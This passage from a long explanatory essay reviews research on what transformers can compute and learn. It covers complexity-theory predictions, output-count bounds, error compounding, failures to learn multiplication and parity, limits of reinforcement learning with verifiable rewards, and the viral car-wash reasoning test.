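C-RASP did best of the theories that cover all the tasks. For small networks tested at their training size, TC0 and MPC did slightly worse than a rule that uses no information about transformers. For the pretrained models, predicting that every task is hard scored higher than all seven theories, because those models passed only two of the 17 tasks. Part of a theory's score therefore comes from how many tasks it predicts are hard. Altabaa and his co-authors also chose tasks on which the theories disagree, so the scores do not show how well a theory would do on tasks in general.

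"Hard" predictions were much more reliable than "easy" ones. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 hard predictions in the matrix came true (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 easy ones (57%). An easy prediction often rests on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, and training may never find them. In other cases, it means only that the theory does not rule the task out. For example, TC0 is only an upper bound, and MPC lets each position do unlimited computing, which no real network can.

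Networks can also fail at a task that theory predicts is hard, but for a different reason. Parity is outside star-free, AC0 and C-RASP, so a network limited to any of these classes could not compute it. But the small networks could not fit even their training examples, which looks more like a learning failure. Accuracy on binary addition varied widely between training runs and rose with more data, which also suggests that the networks could have represented a solution.

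When theories of transformers failed, it was often because they left out a feature of real transformers. Theories that assume hard attention wrongly predict that transformers can't compute majority, because real attention can average over a whole text. C-RASP can count but can't look up an item by its content, so it predicts that even one-hop induction is hard, yet small transformers learned that task and generalized to longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for a certain family of lookup tasks, the C-RASP program must grow exponentially, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width that grows only linearly.

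The results from the language models are harder to interpret. As the inputs grew, the models failed at majority and at looking up the symbol in a given position, though much smaller transformers had learned both. This is evidence that the architecture didn't cause these two failures. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the small transformers had a separate token for every position they might have to look up, while the language models had to work from ordinary text.

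GPT-5, a model from August 2025, was then tested on the same tasks with reasoning on, and it solved most of the task settings at the largest size, 128. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one lookup task that combines three bits. The bracket failures probably came from the answer format, which required a list of every legal next symbol after each position. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's answers ran out of tokens, depending on the input format, but excluding them would not have changed any grade. GPT-5 also solved reachability, which no model had solved with reasoning off. This is the result to expect from the theorems about chain of thought, but it comes from only one model, and graphs with 128 points are small.

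### A limit on the number of outputs

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of outputs by counting the prompts a transformer can distinguish. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a network can distinguish only a limited number of prompts. If it always picks the most probable next token, each prompt leads to one output, so there cannot be more outputs than distinguishable prompts.

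Suppose the prompt consists of m vectors, each a list of d numbers between −r and r, and the network cannot distinguish numbers closer together than ε. Then there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^n possible outputs of length n. Some outputs are therefore out of reach once

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

Beyond that length, each extra token divides the share of outputs within reach by V.

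Pythia-160M, a small open model, has d = 768 and V = 50,304. Meyer and his co-authors measured r at 63.62 and set ε to 2^(−10), or about 0.001. Each number in a vector can then take about 130,000 distinguishable values. The natural logarithms of 130,000 and 50,304 are about 11.78 and 10.83, so the limit is 768 × 11.78 / 10.83, or about 836 output tokens for each prompt vector.

To test how close real models come to the theoretical limit, the team froze each model and tried to adjust the prompt vectors until it reproduced a given passage from a book. Nearly all attempts succeeded up to some passage length, beyond which the success rate fell sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. For Pythia-160M, the theoretical limit was 9.24 times the measured value, so the measured value was about 90 tokens per vector. Across seven models,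 the ratio ranged from about 8 to 20. A refined calculation lowered the range to about 5 to 11, so the abstract's "factor less than 10" does not quite hold for every model.

This limit hardly matters for ordinary typed prompts. There are only V^m prompts of m tokens, so a model that always picks the most probable token can produce at most V^m different outputs from them. Any program that gives one answer per input has the same limit. People don't notice it because they want a sensible essay rather than a particular random string. The limit could matter for systems that compress a long document into a few vectors and later need to recover the exact text.

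Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit that holds for prompts of any length, using a stronger assumption about which prompts a network confuses. They relate this limit to copying. Models trained to copy random strings of up to about 50 characters copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly on longer ones. But with Pythia's values and the same ε, the formula gives a maximum length that is a number with more than 4,000 digits, far longer than any string that fits into a model's context window. It seems more likely that the models failed to learn a copying method that works beyond the training lengths. Meyer and colleagues leave a numerical test of this second limit to future work.

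As the paper notes, the counting argument applies to any architecture with finite precision and bounded internal numbers, so replacing the transformer would not remove the limit.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun has a well-known argument against producing text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake that takes the answer off course. The chance that 100 tokens contain no such mistake is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. By this argument, long answers should almost always be wrong.

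The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that any mistake makes the answer wrong and that the chance of a mistake is the same at each token, regardless of earlier tokens. A model that can reread its own text may notice a mistake and correct it. If it corrects nine out of ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises to about 90%. At 1,000 tokens, that chance is back to 37%, so this kind of correction only postpones the problem. A reliable check on the whole answer helps more. With a 37% chance of success per attempt and a test that recognises a correct answer, five independent attempts succeed about 90% of the time, but they take five times the computation.

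Measured errors do not follow LeCun's curve either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi. They report that the formula that assumes independent errors fits the data poorly. In their model, small errors in attention build up across the text and cause a wrong token only when they cross a threshold. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then declines as a power of the length, which is slower than exponential.

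Their formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made beforehand. The formula also failed completely in one case. But it suggests that errors within an answer are related, which the simple argument ignores. Raju and Netrapalli agree with LeCun that accuracy falls as tasks get longer. The results for GPT-5 go against the stronger reading, that writing more should make a model worse. With reasoning on, GPT-5 wrote far more tokens and solved far more tasks.

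### The Sikkas' argument about complexity

Vishal Sikka and Varin Sikka claim in *Hallucination Stations* that language models cannot reliably carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. According to a Financial Express columnist's summary, they argue that a transformer does a finite amount of computing for each response. If a task needs more, the model cannot do it, and instead of stopping it produces a fluent but wrong answer. The model cannot check such an answer either, because checking may also need more computing than it has.

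The argument relies on a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, which shows that some problems require a minimum amount of computation whatever algorithm is used. Unlike the argument about reachability, this one does not depend on an unproven conjecture. A transformer performs on the order of n² attention operations to read n tokens, so a single pass cannot solve a problem that needs n³ operations once the input is long enough.

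A transformer does a limited amount of computing per token, but a response can have many tokens. A model that writes a long chain of thought does much more computing than one that answers at once, and the theorems of Merrill and Sabharwal and of Li and colleagues show that this extra work can solve harder problems. For any given number of tokens, some tasks are still out of reach, just as some are for a laptop that has to finish within an hour.

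The other reply is that a model can write a program for a large calculation and let a computer run it. The Financial Express columnist objects that the model must first decide to do so, and that a model unaware of its own limits may try the calculation without a tool. This can happen, but it does not follow from the theorem. Recognising that a task is hard is often much easier than doing it. A model only has to see that two numbers have twelve digits each to know that it should use a tool to multiply them, and developers can train it to delegate all such calculations.

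The point about checking is stronger. If a model claims that a route through a graph exists, anyone can verify it link by link. If it claims that no route exists, a checker may have to search everything reachable from the starting point. For some problems, checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it, so a second model with the same compute limit would not help. The same would be true of a human checker, though.

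Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go further and call hallucination mathematically inevitable. One reason they give is that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. A model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases, but it can avoid these errors if it is allowed to say "I don't know". They note that their results do not depend on the architecture. Limits that apply to every computer can't explain why models are bad at tasks that other programs do easily.

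## Can a transformer fail to learn what it is able to compute?

Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC0, so the theorems about single passes don't explain why transformers are often bad at it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to multiply two four-digit numbers, and it got almost no answers right. When they trained a network of identical design in a different way, it got every test problem right.

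### What each digit of a product depends on

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that in 12 the 2 is digit 0 and the 1 is digit 1. To find digit k of the answer, multiply every pair of digits whose positions add up to k, add up the results, and then add the carry from the digit before. This sum is the running value:

running value for digit k = (sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

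The last digit of the running value is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the steps are:

- Ones: 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8 and carry nothing.
- Tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 1 × 3 = 3, plus the carried 1, makes 4. Write 4.

In multiplication, carries make each digit of the answer depend on everything to its right. Two four-digit numbers give sixteen pairs of digits to multiply. The ones digit of the answer depends on one of those pairs, the fourth digit from the right on ten, and the seventh on all sixteen. The running value for a digit is the sum of the products in its column plus the carry from the right. From this number alone, a network can work out both the digit to write and the carry to pass on.

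### One network trained in three ways

Bai and colleagues used a network with two layers of four attention heads each because it was the smallest design they could get to succeed. The training set had 80,800 problems, written with the ones digit first so that the carries run in the same direction as the writing.

In ordinary training, the network saw only problems and answers. It got about 1% of products entirely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. Training it for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better.

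Bai and colleagues' second method was implicit chain of thought, a technique that Yuntian Deng and colleagues had developed. At first, the training examples include the working. For 12 × 34, this is 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the program deletes eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer are left. The finished network writes the answer without any working, and it got all 1,000 test problems right.

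In the third method, which never shows the network any intermediate steps, Bai and colleagues attached two simple readouts to the second layer and added a penalty to the training loss whenever a readout differed from the true running value. The network reached 99% accuracy. The readouts only provide a training signal, and the network does not need them to answer.

All three networks have the same design and size, so the one that failed could also multiply four-digit numbers with the right weights, and gradient descent can find those weights. It failed because ordinary training did not find them, and changing only the training fixed the problem.

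Bai and colleagues say that scaling does not help, but their evidence for this is mixed. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with two billion weights and saw it level off at 95%, far above the small network's 1%. A large enough network, or the data that went with it, may therefore be enough to reach high accuracy without hints. The small network trained on 80,800 problems, only about 0.1% of the possible pairs of four-digit numbers. More problems of the same kind probably would not have helped, though, because it got only about 1% of its training problems right too.

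### Where ordinary training got stuck

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss separately for each digit of the answer. The network learned the ones, tens and leading digits almost perfectly within a few steps, and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four digits in between. All the remaining gradient came from those four digits, yet their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. The 12-layer network failed to learn the same digits.

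Two tests suggest that the failed network never computed the running value, rather than computing it and failing to use it. In the first, the researchers replaced one digit of the problem and measured how much the network's scores for each answer digit changed. In the network trained with disappearing working, the middle digits of the answer responded properly to the earlier digits they depend on, but in the failed network they did not. In the second test, the researchers tried to read the running value out of each network's internal numbers, which worked much better on the successful network.

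The successful network divides the work between its two layers. At each position, a first-layer head reads one digit from each factor and stores information about that pair there. When the network writes an answer digit, second-layer heads retrieve the pairs it needs from those positions. This division may explain why ordinary training gets stuck, though Bai and colleagues do not test that. The stored pairs help only if the second layer retrieves the right ones, so a small improvement in either layer alone does little to reduce the training error. The penalty on the running value changes this, because computing the intermediate result reduces the error even before the network can use that result.

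### Parity and the cost of depending on every bit

Parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) shows the same kind of failure. The small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not fit even their training examples. The shortest strings had eight bits, so there were only 256 possible inputs, and a lookup table with 256 entries would have scored 100%. Each string appeared about 256 times in the largest training set, but the five networks trained on it scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on their own training examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

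In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak hand-constructed transformer weights that compute parity, but they could not get a network to find such weights by training. They noticed that a small change to one of their weights made the loss much larger. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this fragility is unavoidable.

Their explanation uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For parity on 100 bits it is 100, because flipping any bit switches the number of 1s between odd and even. For majority on 100 bits it is about 8, because a flip changes the answer only when the vote is close. For a task whose answer is just the first bit, it is 1.

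Attention averages over positions, so with n bits, flipping one changes an average by only about 1/n. For parity, that tiny change must reverse the answer, so the network has to amplify it, and longer strings need more amplification. Layer normalisation can do this because it rescales a position's internal numbers to a standard spread. If the original spread is very small, the rescaling greatly magnifies tiny differences, but it also magnifies the effect of tiny changes to the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long enough inputs, even a very small random change to a transformer that computes parity ruins its answers on average. The theorem requires the network to be more than 12 times as wide as it is deep, which ordinary models easily satisfy. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers.

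Gradient descent adjusts weights in many small steps, so a solution is hard to find if all the nearby weight settings compute something else. But the weights for majority can lie in a broad region of good settings.

Hahn and Rofin checked this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each length and task. They measured how much a network's output changed when they made small random changes to its weights. For parity, this sensitivity rose steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the average of all bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs on 25-bit parity, it rose sharply when the loss dropped to zero, as expected if training had reached a narrow minimum of the loss.

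Intermediate steps solve the problem. A network can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. With such steps, the transformers remained stable up to about 300 bits. Like the running value in multiplication, each partial parity summarizes the bits read so far in a single quantity that the next step needs.

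The sensitivity result concerns very long inputs, so it cannot explain why networks fail at eight bits. Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned parity at 25 bits in some runs (they discarded the runs that did not converge), so the total failure at eight bits in the 2026 comparison is probably due partly to that experiment's training recipe. The proof also covers networks in which every position can attend to every other, whereas language models attend only to earlier positions. It describes where solutions lie among the possible weights, but not how training moves through them.

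In the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, predictions based on sensitivity were wrong for small networks only on tasks predicted to be easy. One of these tasks is to look up two or three bits at given positions and report whether an odd number of them are 1s. The networks did not learn this task, even though the answer depends on very few bits, but they did learn a version in which the positions were always the same. Low sensitivity therefore does not guarantee that training will work, and combining a lookup with a calculation seems to be a separate difficulty.

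### Finding one link in a list

Altabaa and colleagues found another learning failure in a task that looks trivial. The network reads a list of one-way links between points and must determine whether the list includes a link from one given point to another. Unlike reachability, this requires no path-finding. Small transformers did not learn the task when trained with a label only on the final answer.

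The team then trained the same kind of network with denser supervision, labeling every link in the list according to whether it was the one in question. The best of five runs now passed the 90% threshold at every size from 8 to 256 points except 128, where it reached 87% after a correction for guessing. One network trained on graphs of up to 32 points also worked on graphs of 256.

The dense version also puts the question before the list, so that the network can compare each link with it while reading, whereas the original version puts the question last. Some of the improvement may come from the new order, and the experiment does not separate the two changes. Still, the architecture can handle the original order. With reasoning switched off, the language models in the same study could answer this question on graphs of up to 128 points when the list came first. Those models are far larger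 than the small networks and had far more training.

### Does a hand-made hint count as training signal?

In multiplication and in finding links, a network learned from richer training what it had not learned from answers alone, so someone who blames the training signal can call these cases settled. Children don't learn long multiplication from a list of 80,800 answers either. A teacher shows them the steps, and we don't conclude that their brains have the wrong design.

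A critic can reply that the hint contained the algorithm, because whoever wrote the penalty on the running value already knew how to multiply and had worked out which quantity the network lacked. Bai and colleagues concede that their fix is specific to the task, and they hope that others will find a general one. Nobody can write such a hint for a skill that can't be broken into steps. On this view, the limit is the method of training a transformer by gradient descent on questions and answers, and calling the hint "signal" hides how much of the problem a person had to solve first.

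Parity gives the critic a stronger argument. Hahn and Rofin report that recurrent networks, an older design, learn parity easily and also get longer strings right. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so it can learn to track a running parity without hints. The transformer therefore needs hints on this task because of its design, not because of anything in the data. The defender answers that a transformer also works one step at a time when it writes a chain of thought. Hahn and Rofin agree that the difficulty goes away when the number of computing steps grows with the input.

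I think the defender is right about what these networks can do and the critic is right about what ordinary training finds. They still disagree about whether a transformer can discover useful intermediate steps when nobody supplies them. Reinforcement learning is the main method supposed to make this possible. The model tries out its own chains of thought, and the developer only needs a program that checks the final answer.

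### Problems that stay unlearned although a program checks them

GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt against the others in its group. If one of eight attempts is right, that attempt gets a score of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, and training makes the right attempt more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. This suggests that a model should be able to learn to solve any problem it occasionally gets right.

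Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems that models failed to learn despite solving them at least once during training. They trained three small models on mathematics and studied the hard problems, defined as those a model initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct attempt during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce chance effects, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs gave the same result.

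| Model (billions of weights) | Unlearnable | Learned | No correct attempt in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems, and the rest came out differently from run to run.

Chen and colleagues tried the obvious remedies. They made sure that every group contained one correct attempt, reusing earlier ones where necessary, and loosened the limits on how quickly training can change a model. They also trained on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 attempts each, and showed the smallest model correct solutions written by a larger one. None of this closed the gap. When they had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into parts, the model learned the parts well but still could not solve the originals.

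Their explanation is that learning one problem can help a model learn others. For each problem, they calculated how its correct attempts would change the model's weights. The changes were very similar for easy problems, so progress on one was progress on the others. The changes for unlearnable problems did not resemble those for other problems or each other.

Attempts that reached the correct answer often did so through faulty reasoning. One problem asked for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The model described a square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated its area as 256, multiplied by an unexplained 1/8 and got the right answer, 32, which the checker rewarded. GPT-5-mini, which graded the reasoning, gave low marks to many correct answers on unlearnable problems, and these marks improved little during training.

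Verifiable rewards are therefore not always enough, but this does not show that the transformer architecture is the cause. The larger model that wrote the correct solutions, a Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, is also a transformer. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to what the small models had learned before reinforcement learning. They found that hard problems called for more similar changes in models first trained on an extra 20 billion tokens. But they did not show that those models then learned the problems, and they tested only mathematics and models of up to three billion weights.

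A reward that gives credit for partial progress may help too. Chen and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues, who found that with such a reward, models can learn problems they never solve at first. The penalty on the running value played a similar role in multiplication.

### More ability or more reliability?

Even where reinforcement learning works, researchers disagree about what it adds. It might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems that it could already solve now and then. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

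pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (before reinforcement learning) solves each one in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and the other in 0.1%. With a single attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to about 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, where one correct attempt is enough, the base model scores about 99% and the trained model only about 55%, because it has almost stopped producing solutions to the other problem.

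Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k was small and base models did better when k was large. This held for several families of models and in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, could add new ways of reasoning.

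Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. They used problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, which they checked with another AI model and partly by hand.

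They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on a test with many physics questions.

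Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k for programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests, and the trained models still kept their lead on most versions of a coding benchmark. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model through distillation, so this result shows that reinforcement learning can add something after distillation. It is weaker evidence about models that have not been distilled.

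Neither measure can show that an ability is entirely new. A language model gives almost every text a tiny probability, so even a very poor model would write a correct proof with enough attempts. The claim that a base model could already do something is therefore only meaningful with a limit on the number of attempts. With a limit of 1,024 attempts and a requirement for sound reasoning, the evidence from the AIME favours Wen and colleagues, but it comes from one pair of models and depends on an AI grader.

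Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. They assume that pretraining has already taught the model to tell sound reasoning from unsound. This assumption may fail for the unlearnable problems, since the small models reached right answers through bad reasoning and the reward reinforced it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a June 2026 paper, takes the opposite side from Yue and colleagues. But the two-stage curriculum that Chen and colleagues tried, with the learnable problems first, did not help with the unlearnable ones. If Yue and colleagues are right, a developer could spend heavily on verifiable rewards to fix a weakness and see it persist because the base model produced almost no correct solutions to reinforce. The weakness would look like a limit of the transformer, but the same network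 could still learn the missing solutions from a teacher that had them.

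## Does training on a weakness cure more than the cases trained on?

Training a model on a weakness can fix the cases it was trained on without fixing similar ones. Suppose developers train a model on a thousand corrected examples of a mistake, and it then handles that kind of question well but makes the mistake again when the wording changes. People who blame missing training signal will say the fix proves the signal was missing for the first wording, and that it is still missing for the second. People who blame the architecture, or deep learning as a whole, will say that anyone who had understood the first thousand examples would not need a second thousand.

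When training fixes only the cases trained on, the result is harder to interpret than a full cure or no improvement, because it fits both the architectural explanation and the missing-signal explanation. The two explanations differ over transfer, which is improvement on tasks the model wasn't trained on. Without transfer, developers have to find each variant of a weakness before they can fix it.

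### Multiplication and reversed facts

The standard example is a multiplication experiment in *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, in which GPT-3 learned the sizes it was trained on and failed on a slightly larger one. When they also trained it on worked solutions with every intermediate step written out, it again did well within the trained sizes and badly beyond them. They concluded that it was matching pieces of a problem to pieces of calculation it had seen before, instead of running a general procedure. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but later successes don't settle the question either. Bai and colleagues got a small network to multiply, but they tested it only on four-digit numbers, the size it had trained on.

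The reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but not the other, is a narrower case. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. Training on many rewordings of each fact did not help. GPT-4 showed the same gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

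The same models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they could do the reasoning. The problem was what gradient descent stored from a sentence seen in one direction. This looks like a learning failure with no transfer, since each fact needs its own reversed copy, even with the data remedies in Song and colleagues' survey. A model with a search tool can avoid the problem because the search puts the fact into the prompt.

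### A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest boards

Outsiders can't see the training data of commercial models, so they can't tell exactly which cases the models were trained on. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training his own model on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a string of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. He then trained a GPT-type network only on these strings, to predict the next symbol.

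Bhatia tested the model on 3,000 new random boards, and it solved all but two. On 2,996 of the boards, it played exactly the moves the teaching program would have played. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when he gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also lost on a board that was already solved. It had assigned its first wrong moves on these boards a probability of over 97%.

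The cause is in the training set. Nearly all random boards are well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Accuracy was close to perfect where training boards were plentiful and fell sharply on the easier ones. A test on boards drawn the same way as the training set would have shown 99.9% accuracy and missed the failure on easier boards.

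Yet every one of the million solutions passes through a board that is one move from solved. The network had finished the puzzle a million times, but only after a long run of moves from a scrambled start, and it had never been given a nearly solved board as the starting position. As with the reversed facts, it could not use what it had learned in one form when the problem came in another.

Someone who blames the training signal can point out that adding some easy boards would presumably fix the failures. A critic can answer that a six-year-old who solves hard boards doesn't need to practise easy ones. Bhatia himself was most surprised that his network, unlike a human learner, solved hard boards but failed easy ones. But the network had no other experience, whereas a large language model has read about puzzles and can write a program to solve one. The result therefore shows how such failures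 arise, but not how common they are in large models.

### Has the car-wash question gone away?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kevin asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four told him to walk (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). His question, which resembles the repair-shop question, became a popular test.

Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times. Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to models, but it published every run. It also had a survey firm ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better than that. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time.

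Wunderlich published his results four days after the Mastodon post, too soon for a lab to have retrained a model on it. The five reliable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, must have learned to answer correctly from their general training or from similar questions. Some correct answers were accidental, though. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and food production pollutes, but in the repeat runs it gave the same argument and concluded "walk".

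Later checks found the failure still widespread. In an undated follow-up poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a blogger's retest from May 2026, counted 11 clear passes and 21 clear failures in 51 runs. With their chain of thought switched off, four GPT models from 5.2 to 5.5 gave the same wrong answer word for word. Separately trained networks rarely match this exactly, so the four may have shared much of their training.

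A model could answer correctly without grasping the point if it has simply learned that driving is the safe reply to such questions. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with pairs of questions in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, because the car doesn't need to be there. Similarly, moving a couch has a requirement that moving a lamp doesn't. Human raters confirmed that the edit reversed the sensible choice in each of 100 pairs, and ten models answered every version seven times.

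When the requirement applied, most models did well, and Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes. But all ten models also applied requirements that were not there, in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. They also remained weak on the car-wash type of question, where an object has to be at the destination, choosing correctly 73% of the time, against 92% to 100% for the other types. The average model chose "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. The models were July 2026 versions, and Li and colleagues warn that the viral question may have been in some models' training data. If so, that training did not reliably carry over to the tyre question.

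A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking fell smoothly as the distance grew. A trip to the car wash requires driving at any distance, but all seven models produced a curve of the same shape, only lower. The models treated the need to bring the car as one factor to weigh against distance, when it should have ruled out walking. Six of the seven changed to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

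Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested requests further from the original question. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added figures that make a calculation seem called for. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. Because Wu and colleagues kept the items that a strong model had failed, the scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

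Four models have results on both tests, and one kind of success did little to predict another. The first two columns of figures are from Li and colleagues, and the last is from Wu and colleagues.

| Model | Right when a requirement applied | Applied a requirement that was absent | Avoided the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 44.5% |
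| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 41.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most discriminating of the ten models on the paired questions but ranked near the bottom on the trap questions. The formats explain some of this gap. Li and colleagues offered two options, which draws attention to the choice, while Wu and colleagues asked for help with a task and left the model to notice that it was impossible.

In many cases the models had the knowledge they needed. When Wu and colleagues removed the task and asked only about the underlying fact, models that had just failed could often state it. GLM-5.1 recognised the trap in many of its answers but still went along with the request in 86% of those. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With one short reasoning prompt, the model answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs. When the same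 prompt was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

Wu and colleagues report that a light prompt closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues caution that a test made up entirely of traps also rewards a model for suspecting traps everywhere. They tried three prompts on four models and scored both halves of each pair. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement, which was small.

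### Sotala's argument that the repairs do not count

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) collected simple failures and said he was certain that laboratories could train every one of them away, but that this would not change his mind at all about the need for breakthroughs. He argued that because models can do much harder things, their failures on these simple tasks show that their training has not extended to nearby cases. A general intelligence, in his view, has to cope with cases nobody prepared it for.

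One failure Sotala described involved a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared, although it wrote in its chain of thought that it had checked the moves several times. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, when it is 15. But when Sotala first asked Claude in general terms how to find the shortest solution, it named a suitable method. When he then gave it the puzzle, it wrote a program that found the 15 moves. In a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude had them pose as health inspectors, although they could have used their own legal authority. Sotala suspected that models use the most familiar pattern without checking whether it fits.

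Readers raised several objections:

- Newer models soon solved the sliding puzzle. OpenAI's o3 did it by writing a search program. Sotala had said in advance that such repairs would prove nothing, so this counts against him only if the same models also got better at things he had not listed.
- People transfer badly too. One commenter said that students who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to recognise it once the names and appearances change. The quarter of Wunderlich's human sample who chose to walk lend this some support.
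- Many earlier claims about what language models can never do had fallen within months. Sotala answered that the opposite prediction had a poor record as well, since each new model was supposed to be the one that really reasons.
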